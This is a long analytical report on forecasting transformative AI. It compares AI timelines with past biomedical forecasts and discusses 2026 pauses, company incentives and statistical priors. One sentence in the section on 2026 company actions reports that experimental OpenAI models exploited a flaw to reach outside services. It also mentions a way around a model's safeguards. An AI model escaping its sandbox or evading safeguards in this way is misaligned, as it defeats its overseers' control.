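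It is hard to tell why each project on such a list ended. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but weak batteries would explain it at least as well. In one case that concerns AI itself, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" in the early 1990s and moved the money to applied computing. That delayed one approach to AI, but not because anybody thought it immoral. Maas admits that the past cases don't show a reliable way to restrain a technology. Restraint was most common where a technology had a long development path with no profitable uses along the way, or where one institution controlled it, and neither is true of AI.

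### The pause on gene splicing

The best-documented voluntary pause began on 26 July 1974. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. According to *Trust in Science*, these experiments either put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into self-copying DNA, or joined self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer. Scientists feared that a harmless gut bacterium might be changed into one that causes a new disease.

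Many researchers protested, but everybody complied with the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975, 216 days after the letter, and agreed to resume under strict rules. The NIH issued detailed rules in July 1976, nearly two years after the pause began. More dangerous experiments required more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria. For one class of experiment, researchers had to use strains of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed laws, but none passed. The NIH could enforce its rules because it paid for most of the work.

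The feared diseases never appeared. Berg wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that researchers had done hundreds of millions of these experiments without a documented hazard to public health. He also recalled that useful products arrived later than scientists had predicted in 1975, because manipulating genes was harder than expected. The pause lasted months, and the technical problems probably caused a much longer delay.

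Berg doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes, which involve economic self-interest and hardened moral positions. As at Asilomar, some of the warnings about AI come from the people doing the work. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September 2026 that he hoped the industry would slow down. But in 1974 business had barely begun to profit from gene splicing. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique that November, during the pause, and the first company built on it, Genentech, opened in 1976. AI companies already depend on selling the product that a pause would delay.

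### Why refusing cloning was cheap

Governments gave up very little by banning cloned babies. Four conditions made the ban cheap, and AI meets none of them fully.

Hardly anyone stood to make money from human cloning. Most of the money in reproduction was in IVF, which already worked. Korzekwa considers profit the weakest point in Heninger's cases too, because it is unclear who could have profited from more nuclear power or earlier vaccines. AI is much easier to sell. In June 2026 Anthropic described one suspended model as a commercial product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

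Cloning also had obvious victims, since a failed attempt could leave a woman with a dying or deformed baby. The deaths of cloned lambs and monkeys showed what to expect. The harm from AI is usually harder to see. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, investigators may never learn whether the criminals could have done it without the model. A single disaster with identifiable victims could change this quickly. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power and of challenge trials still cite the Fukushima accident and the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left men with syphilis untreated. The public's reaction to such an event is hard to predict, though. Many people took Chernobyl as a reason to oppose all nuclear reactors, when it was a good argument for building better ones.

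In a Gallup poll in May 2001, 88% of American adults called human cloning morally wrong and 7% called it acceptable. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published on 8 October, found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities in both parties thought it too fast. Wanting AI to develop more slowly is a much milder opinion than thinking it wrong, and a person can hold it while using a chatbot every day.

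Animal cloning is a better comparison for AI. In the same Gallup poll, nearly two-thirds of respondents said it was morally wrong, which is about as much opposition as AI now faces. Companies still went on to clone cattle, polo horses and pets for paying customers. Opposition can also fade when the product works, as it did after the first healthy IVF births.

Finally, people who wanted what cloning offered could get it in other ways. Infertile couples had IVF and donated eggs or sperm, and doctors who wanted patient-matched stem cells could use Yamanaka's method from 2007. AI as a whole has no such substitute. Any single model is easy to replace, so a government can suspend one without much disruption to the public, but the suspension will hardly slow the field.

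### What governments and companies did in 2026

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI security on 21 May 2026 but called it off that day, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). The draft would have let the government examine a powerful new model for up to 90 days before release. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the version Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 days.

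That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This part of the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute, existing or new, that authorised it.

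Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used an existing power to issue an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company shut the models down for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials were worried about a way around the model's safeguards, but that the flaws found this way were minor and other public models could also find them.

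The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back only for American organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to the administration's request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved customers. By August officials had reportedly finished the voluntary framework without publishing it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

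Companies also stopped some of their own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, for the newest models OpenAI intended to release. The pause followed a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on the day of publication. OpenAI paused its most advanced models again on 20 September, after experimental ones had exploited a flaw to reach outside services. It resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

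| Delay | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | training and testing of its most advanced models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | reinforcement learning on models meant for release | about 14 days |
| US export controls, 2026 | all use of Fable 5 | 19 days |
| US executive order, 2026 | release of a model that its developer submits | up to 30 days for each model |
| Berg letter to Asilomar, 1974–1975 | two types of gene-splicing experiment | 216 days |
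| British cloning law, 2001 | placing a cloned embryo in a woman | 25 years so far, or about 9,100 days |
| US nuclear power | completion of any reactor begun after 1978 | about 45 years, or 16,400 days |

The British law has lasted about 480 times as long as the Fable 5 shutdown. The comparison is a little unfair, because any AI delay from 2026 that has already ended must be short. The limits on Mythos 5 and the postponement of OpenAI's training run had no end date when they were announced. The cloning bans would also have looked like a brief interruption 19 days after President Clinton cut off federal money. In 2026, governments and companies showed that they can stop AI work within hours, but so far they have been eager to restart it.

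### Release and development

Limits on release affect a forecast very differently from limits on research. Suppose the government reviews every new model for 30 days. The tenth model then reaches the public 30 days late, not 300, because the company can train each model while officials examine the one before. But if research slows permanently, the delay grows over time. If a milestone is three years away and research runs 10% slower from now on, the milestone arrives four months late. A safety measure that permanently slows research could therefore delay AI more than a dramatic but temporary pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. That won't slow its research by 20%, since monitoring is only part of what its computers do, but the extra computing continues after a pause ends.

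The June directive mainly stopped customers from using two finished models. It also cut off Anthropic's foreign employees, which must have slowed some of the company's own work. But METR estimated that Anthropic had begun improving its models about twice as fast, and the year covered by that estimate included those 19 days. Any effect on development was therefore too small to stand out.

This separation may not last if restrictions continue for years. Until about 1970, nuclear power became cheaper by a steady fraction each time total capacity doubled. Regulation and protest then reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn and the technology stayed expensive. Korzekwa is very unsure how far this applies to AI, because a laboratory can improve a dangerous system without releasing it. But customers' payments help buy the chips for the next model, so a ban on sales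 that lasted years would probably slow research too, unless a government replaced the lost revenue.

Which laws could delay AI therefore depends on the event being forecast. The AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher could exist inside a company that is not allowed to sell it. But transformative AI needs people to use it, so a release ban could postpone it even if research continued.

### Rival states and committed money

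The strongest objection to expecting a long delay is that no country wants to stop alone. Trump gave this reason for dropping the May order. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, warns that American limits on releasing models could help Chinese companies develop and sell competing ones. Cloning involved no such race. Governments that could not agree on a treaty still passed their own bans on cloning babies, because none feared that a rival would gain power by producing them.

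Heninger's work partly supports the idea that regulation could delay AI. Innovation depends on clusters of skilled people, money and suppliers, and when regulation destroys a cluster, it usually doesn't move abroad. AI also needs expensive chips, and at several stages of their production only one or a few companies in the world can do the work, so regulators have few firms to watch. These constraints work best against new entrants. China already has large AI companies, so an American ban would leave a working cluster there. Similarly, most nuclear weapons programmes ended, but the United States and the Soviet Union both built the bomb.

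China may impose limits on AI for its own reasons. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Nobody can yet measure any resulting delay in days, because the plan has not stopped any work. The plan would matter most if it made an agreement with Washington easier. OpenAI has said it will argue for international standards on "when and how development should slow or stop". Such standards would remove much of the disadvantage of stopping first.

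The money committed to AI makes a long pause harder. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion by late October, mostly for data centres and related costs, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes some unrelated items, but spending on this scale gives companies, lenders and builders a strong reason to oppose a ban. Cloning had no comparable investment. Even so, money already spent does not guarantee that a technology will go ahead. The Long Island Lighting Company spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham nuclear plant near New York and finished it in the 1980s, but gave it up before it sold any electricity commercially, largely because local officials would not approve an evacuation plan.

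Delays of days or weeks have already happened several times, so they are likely to happen again. A delay of years would probably need a disaster that the public blamed on AI, or an agreement between the United States and China. Both are possible, and a forecaster who ignores them will give dates that are somewhat too early.

### Writing the condition into a forecast

Watson's 1971 forecast for human cloning allowed for a government speeding the work up, but not for governments following his advice and restricting it. An AI forecaster can avoid this omission by estimating the chance of a deliberate slowdown, and the chance of reaching a milestone with and without one. Suppose the chance of some milestone by the end of 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 15%. The overall forecast is then 0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 20%, or 54%.

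A reader who sees only "60%" cannot tell which of these numbers it is. Two forecasters who agree completely about the science can differ by several points, or by many if one of them expects a treaty. Lifland and colleagues made their 2027 date conditional on no "substantial" slowdown, a term that still needs a number. For example, a slowdown could count as substantial if law or company policy stops training at the leading developer for more than 90 days in total. By that rule, OpenAI's two completed pauses, about 25 days together, would not void a forecast about OpenAI. The training run that it put on hold might, so forecasters would also have to decide whether stopping one large run counts.

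A scorer could instead extend the forecast's deadline by the number of days lost. A 25-day pause would move a deadline at the end of 2027 to 25 January 2028. This is fairer than voiding the forecast, because a pause of less than a month would not excuse a forecast whose milestone had still not been reached in 2030.

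## Do money and publicity distort AI dates in the same way?

Some of the worst cloning forecasts came from people and groups that wanted money or attention, such as Richard Seed and Clonaid, and some gene therapy researchers helped to oversell their trials. AI companies need far more money than any of them did, and the companies' leaders often say that machines will soon match humans, so it is reasonable to suspect that they choose their dates to please investors.

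The Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* makes the charge bluntly. It complains that Anthropic raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's, filed to go public and then warned that the technology might be getting too dangerous to keep building, "In that order." But fast progress could have caused all three, because it attracts investors and alarms the people who see it up close.

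Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, gives better evidence of a motive. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, but it had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. An investor who thought self-improving AI was thirty years away would have little reason to help fund that spending.

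### Dates from the same months

If money explains the early dates, informed people who aren't selling AI should give later ones. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is the easiest company leader to compare with them, because he repeats his forecast and defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said in April that AGI was very likely within five years, in June that it was three to five years away, and in October, to the *Wall Street Journal*, that it was two to three. Between June and October, the early end of his range became about eight months earlier and the late end about twenty months earlier.

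| When | Hassabis | Forecasting groups | Panels and sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2026 | AGI very likely by 2031 | AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo): Automated Coder, median mid-2028 | Forecasting Research Institute panel: AI that beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, median 2050 |
| October–November 2026 | AGI between late 2028 and late 2029 | AI Futures Project: AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, 35–65% before 2028; Sentinel: superhuman AI about 2028 | Ege Erdil: full automation, median 2040 |

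In the autumn, the AI Futures Project gave an earlier date than Hassabis did for an event at least as hard to reach. In 2001, by contrast, the people promising a cloned baby gave much earlier dates than the scientists who had cloned animals. Company leaders' dates do lean early, as Todd found, but only slightly, while the cloning promoters' delay ratios are already between 12 and 25.

The forecasting groups have interests too. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause, and an early date makes a pause look more urgent. They also relied mostly on METR's assessment, which drew on Anthropic's private data, so in November Anthropic and the forecasters were partly using the same evidence.

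Hassabis revised his date about two weeks before METR published, so he had other reasons. According to the Chinese report, one was the progress of Isomorphic Labs, a drug company he also runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May. Isomorphic plans to start its first human trial by the end of 2026. A forecast of general AI deserves less weight when it rests on the progress of a company that the forecaster is raising money for and that has not yet tested a drug in a person.

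Leaders' spending is harder to fake than their statements. According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account of a podcast interview, Sam Altman said that in early 2025 OpenAI worried that its revenue would not keep up with the computing power it was buying, so it started consumer and media products partly to use the chips. Revenue then grew faster than anyone in the industry expected, and Altman now calls the plan absurd. So OpenAI was hedging against slow growth at about the time he was writing that AI agents might join the workforce that year, and the hedge turned out to be too cautious. Seed had no laboratory, whereas AI companies have made large commitments. Those commitments suggest that the companies believe their own forecasts, although they also need their investors to keep believing.

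### The threshold in Anthropic's filing

In November 2026 Anthropic put a forecast about its own research into a securities filing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on safeguards for more capable models, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains how a company that still employs all its researchers can meet it:

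- Capabilities improve by two years' worth in one year, measured against the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and against the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration is likely.
- Anthropic either observes this doubling or expects it.

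The wording changed quickly. In the first version, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a big acceleration until after it had happened. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added that this had already happened and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying that no current model exceeded the threshold. A day earlier it had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it did not think had met the threshold. The assessment is compatible with the 10 November statement because it covers a single model, while the statement is about where the research is heading.

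A good argument for counting expectations is that benchmarks measure finished models, so the research behind a faster trend is already over by the time scores show it. A company that waited for proof would introduce its safeguards too late.

The timing still looks convenient. On 11 November, Euronews' *What we know about AI giant Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO plans* (2026) reported that the company was aiming for a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. But Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which would be odd if the company wanted publicity. Investors can also sue over a materially false statement in a filing like this, a risk that Seed and Clonaid never took.

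The statement also places a burden on Anthropic, because the policy calls for extra security work, monitoring of its own staff and AI systems, and reports that outsiders review. The burden would have been much heavier under the policy's first version, from 2023. According to Tech Trenches, the company promised in that version to pause if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to following its strictest recommendations unless the rest of the industry does, so the filing is only weakly against the company's interest.

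Nobody can score it as a forecast, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or by when. Its forecasts for those models are among the material it had METR leave out. Anthropic could easily fix this by naming a measure and a date, such as the rate at which its scores on a public index will be rising at the end of 2027.

### Reasons to give a later date

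Companies also gain from sounding less advanced than they are, because regulators are more likely to step in if they think a dangerous capability is close. METR thought that Anthropic's public report in August understated its speed-up. METR also found it plausible that the company had crossed its threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that. Mowshowitz thinks the S-1 plays down the danger quite a lot, because Anthropic wants to look like a normal company to investors. Hassabis, while bringing his own date forward, told the *Journal* that laws written before people understand the technology would almost certainly be wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. He may well believe both things, but together they also suit Google.

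Sceptics who have publicly dismissed an early date, as Gary Marcus did with Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, hurt their reputations if they change their minds. Late dates are also safer to give, because someone who forecasts 2027 could look foolish in a year, while someone who forecasts 2050 can't be shown to have missed until 2051.

### Changing one's mind

Statements that hurt the speaker deserve extra weight. On 23 August Altman admitted in an interview that he had overestimated how fast AI would change the world. According to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he had expected GPT-4 to shake up the software industry soon after it appeared in 2023. Three years later he thought he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people, including himself. He still copies and pastes from his email and keeps to-do lists by hand, although he has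 Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. His admission is bad news for anyone counting on quick sales, and it fits the weak productivity figures. But it was fairly easy for him to make, because he blamed slow customers and not the product.

Altman went further on a podcast released on 6 December. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that Altman wants governments to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and that he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well. Altman, who calls himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist", said he found this conclusion hard to accept. A limit would cost OpenAI money, though much less if it also applied to every competitor. Altman also predicted nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold, but gave no years and said it was hard to tell whether they would take a hundred years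 or a thousand. These undated promises resemble those biologists made for cloned stem cells in 2001.

Daniel Kokotajlo has no AI company to promote. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. The blog's author helped to write *AI 2027*, so this assessment is not neutral. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022, and he left in 2024 after a public split. His group has since moved its dates both earlier and later, and a promoter would rarely move them later.

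Forecasters without a financial stake can still misjudge. In its April update, the AI Futures Project explained that Kokotajlo had lowered one requirement for the Automated Coder because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had thought an AI would need to finish, with 80% reliability, coding tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year. He may have been right, but he based that part of the revision on an impression rather than a measurement.

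### What outsiders can check

Publicity can distort a claim only until somebody checks it. Hwang's first paper on cloned stem cells stood for almost two years because outsiders could not test his cell lines, whereas the Riemann hypothesis proof took a day to certify. The proof also did little for Anthropic's share price, which fell below the offer price within four days of the release, according to AI Forecast Ledger's news log, *The Wire* (2026).

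*Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes a research system, built on an unreleased Anthropic model, that took three days to prove a quantum conjecture from 2008. Mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model, but they can't tell from it how many other problems the system failed on or how much help it had.

| Claim | Who can check it | How long it takes |
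|---|---|---|
| a computer-checked proof | anyone with the proof checker | about a day |
| a released model's score on a public benchmark | outside testers | days or weeks |
| an internal speed-up in research | evaluators whom the company lets in | about 11 weeks for METR |
| an expected future speed-up | nobody yet | until the models exist |
| the arrival of "AGI", undefined | nobody | never |

The forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027 is based mainly on how much AI speeds up research inside companies, which is much harder to check than a proof. Outsiders can be confident that AI has become very good at mathematics, but to know how much it speeds up a company's research, they have to trust METR, which has to trust much of the company's data.

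### What "AGI" means this year

A forecast can also come true too easily if the definition of the event loosens as the date approaches. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and for years the term also mattered in the company's contract with Microsoft. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI achieved, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

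OpenAI's charter defines AGI as machines that do most paid work better than people, and nobody has shown that such machines exist. Brockman's definition required only that the claim feel reasonable. Some headlines dropped even his hedge, as in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Anyone who had forecast AGI for 2026 could now cite the company's president in support.

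Hassabis defines AGI as having all the cognitive abilities of the mind. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* loosens this to human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Today's models might meet the looser definition, since they write, program and prove theorems. They would fail Hassabis's if they lack any ability that people have, such as learning a new job over several months. If a company announces AGI in 2029, anyone scoring his forecast will have to go back to what he said in 2026.

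"Singularity" is used even more loosely. ABC News published *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) on 27 July, and in December Sanders quoted Altman as saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity".

A company can change a definition honestly. When Anthropic reworded its research threshold in April 2026, it stated in a dated public note that the new text was clearer and did not significantly change the substance. Outsiders can compare the two versions and dispute that. But Anthropic still decides for itself whether it has met the threshold, just as the FDA's own decisions determined whether its forecast of approvals came true.

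"Artificial womb" is ambiguous in the way "AGI" is, because people use it for both partial and full ectogenesis. But the Philadelphia team never claimed to have fulfilled Haldane's forecast, and anyone could see that its lambs had spent most of their gestation inside a ewe. Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI can't be settled by looking at it, so a scorer has to rely on a definition written down before the launch.

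## How far should this record move a forecast of transformative AI?

A forecaster who has defined transformative AI still has to choose a date or a probability. Biomedical forecasts were often wrong by years or decades, but AI forecasts won't necessarily be wrong by the same factor, so multiplying their dates by it could be a mistake.

### Three open forecasts

Three biomedical forecasts whose events have not happened suggest what that factor might be in December 2026.

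| Forecast | Years allowed | Years elapsed | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flake, April 2017: first human trial of partial ectogenesis | 3, or 5 with two years' grace | 9.6 | at least 3.2, or 1.9 with the grace |
| Watson, May 1971: birth of a cloned human | 20 to 50 | 55.6 | at least 1.1 to 2.8 |
| Haldane's fictional student, February 1923: first child from full ectogenesis | 28 | 103.8 | at least 3.7 |

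Flake's forecast is still unresolved because nobody seems to have started a human trial. El Español's *La incubadora líquida que reproduce las funciones del útero materno para neonatos* (6 November 2026) describes the Barcelona project fetaLife as ahead of its only two competitors and still preparing its first trial.

### Why multiplying goes wrong

Multiplying the time left until each forecast date by 3.2 would move the AI Futures Project's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2030, and Ege Erdil's median for full automation from 2040 to about 2070. This would add thirty years to one of the most cautious forecasts but only two and a half to the boldest. Erdil's date is late because he already expects obstacles, so the multiplier would count them twice.

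The factor also depends on which cases are chosen. Anderson and Collins were too pessimistic about reading DNA, with delay ratios of about 0.2 and 0.5. Using those forecasts instead would make Erdil's date earlier, between 2029 and 2033.

The ratio of an open forecast also keeps growing. If no trial starts, Flake's ratio will reach 3.5 in October 2027, although his 2017 judgement will not have changed. Claims of "never", such as McGrath and Solter's, have no ratio, and leaving them out removes some of the worst pessimistic errors.

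Recent forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too late, so multiplying the time they allowed would have made them less accurate. Researchers forecast that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem in about 2054. A factor of 3.2 would have moved that date to about 2120, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in 2026.

### Counting the forecasts that are still open

Doctors have a similar problem when a study ends and some patients are still alive. They know only that those patients survived at least until then. Survival analysis, the statistical method for such data, uses this partial information without guessing when the patients will die.

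A forecast "survives" until the event it predicted happens. The usual calculation, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, takes the delay ratios in order. Each time an event happens, it multiplies a running product by the fraction of surviving forecasts that still survive afterwards. A forecast whose event hasn't happened counts as surviving up to its present ratio, then drops out without counting as a success or a failure.

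The table applies this to nine biomedical forecasts, using the last date when a forecast gave a range. It leaves out Haldane's fictional date, the cloning promoters' forecasts and claims that something would "never" happen.

| Delay ratio | Forecast | Waiting just before | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Anderson, reading all of a person's genes | 9 | 89% |
| 0.5 | Collins, genome for under $1,000 | 8 | 78% |
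| 0.7, open | Collins, gene-based treatments for most diseases | 7 | 78% |
| 0.9 | UK Department of Health, gene therapy licences | 6 | 65% |
| 1.1, open | Watson, cloned human; Gottlieb and Marks, yearly approvals | 5 | 65% |
| 1.7 | Collins, gene therapy products for a few conditions | 3 | 43% |
| 1.9 | Goldsmith, gene therapy available for some illnesses | 2 | 22% |
| 3.2, open | Flake, first human trial | 1 | 22% |

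The estimated median ratio is 1.7, the point at which the share of forecasts still open falls below half. Using only the five forecasts whose events have happened would give a median of 0.9 and suggest that the experts were about right. Treating the open forecasts as if their events had happened today would give 1.1.

By this estimate, about 35% of the events had happened by the forecast date. Without the two forecasts about reading DNA, which didn't require treating anybody, the figure is 17%. That is one success in six forecasts, and even if the six were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

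The method also assumes that an open forecast is as likely to come true from here on as the others were at the same stage. That is doubtful for human cloning, which many countries have banned. If some of the events never happen, the true median is higher than 1.7.

### A starting point from past research projects

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, also tried to learn from other technologies, but without using forecasts. He asked what probability of AGI someone should assign if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field, and had heard only how much effort went into it each year and that it had not yet succeeded. This probability is a prior, a starting point that other evidence can then change. He defined AGI as programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost.

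The simplest approach is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success. After 64 years without AGI, from 1957 to 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance over the 16 years to 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, though hardly any ambitious research project succeeds that quickly.

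Davidson therefore made four assumptions adjustable:

- the chance of success on the first trial
- the year when serious effort began
- what counts as a trial, such as a year of work or a 1% increase in computing power
- how fast the estimated chance falls as failures accumulate

With his usual setting for the last of these, if the first-year chance is 1 in N and n years have passed without success, the chance of success within the next m years is m ÷ (N − 1 + n + m). A first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%, by 2036.

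The first-year chance matters most, and Davidson based it on four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1 in 3,000, perhaps 1 in 300 or even 1 in 50 | most |
| technology that transforms work and society | below 1 in 130 | somewhat |
| other important technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1 in 100 | weakly |
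| notable mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 | least |

Davidson settled on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. His results for AGI by 2036 also depended on what he counted as a trial:

| Trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| a calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| a 1% increase in total years of research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| a 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

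He averaged over these versions, allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and put the probability of AGI at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%.

That is far below the AI Futures Project's 35–65% before 2028, mainly because Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about what AI systems can do. In 2021 he thought this exclusion made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI, but it now probably makes them too low.

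### Objections to Davidson's method

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's method on the forum LessWrong, called the framework "useless" because research has no clear-cut "first trial". Davidson had anticipated part of this objection. He also modelled AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order, and after about fifty years of effort the two models gave yearly chances of AGI within a factor of two of each other. But the second model left the number of remaining steps uncertain and allowed for there being only one.

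Hindsight is harder to remove. Davidson conceded in the comments under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing the work, that knowing AGI had not arrived by 2020 may have influenced his range for the first-year chance. If so, he counted the years without AGI twice and made the range too low.

In the same discussion he agreed that the method should work for other ambitious technologies. Full ectogenesis is a good test. Suppose the effort began in 1955, with the first patent for an artificial uterus, and the first-year chance was again 1 in 300. The chance of a birth between 2027 and 2036 is then 10 ÷ (299 + 71 + 10), or 2.6%. The calendar-year version also gives 2.6% for AGI over that period. Counting trials by research effort instead would give different estimates, because far more people work on AI and the artificial placenta teams aim only at partial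 ectogenesis. But a method that gives both technologies the same probability unless such details are added should not count for much once better evidence is available.

The rates in a reference class can also change abruptly. Davidson's figure for mathematical conjectures, based on the best data he had, implies that fewer than one in a hundred open conjectures would be resolved in six months. In the six months to December 2026, 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems were resolved. The two lists of problems differ, but that can't explain a roughly hundredfold gap.

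Davidson proposed testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important. His central estimate of the chance of success in the first year implies that scientists should achieve about a quarter of such goals within a century of serious effort. Haldane's 1923 lecture would supply a few candidates, but someone would also have to find the goals that have since been forgotten.

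### Are reference classes too arbitrary?

Some people think that no past record can help, because every event belongs to many classes and each class gives a different answer. Transformative AI is an ambitious technology that sounded like science fiction, as human cloning did, which suggests a late date. It is also software that companies can copy and sell within days, which suggests an early one. Forecasters can therefore choose the class that gives the date they want. That choice can matter a lot, since in Davidson's results, moving the first-year chance from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50 raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 0.5% to 12%.

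In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that reference classes are harder to avoid than they seem, because the problem of choosing one affects versions of all the main theories of probability, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. The theories that escape the problem, he says, leave unclear why anyone should use a probability to guide a decision.

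AI forecasting illustrates his point. Someone who extrapolates test scores has also chosen a class, the tests whose scores were rising, and has assumed that the work that matters belongs to it. Evidence specific to AI has misled forecasters too. According to Sarma and colleagues, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which compared computing power with estimates for the human brain, gave a median of about 2050 for AGI. Analysts who use newer trends in similar models get about 2030.

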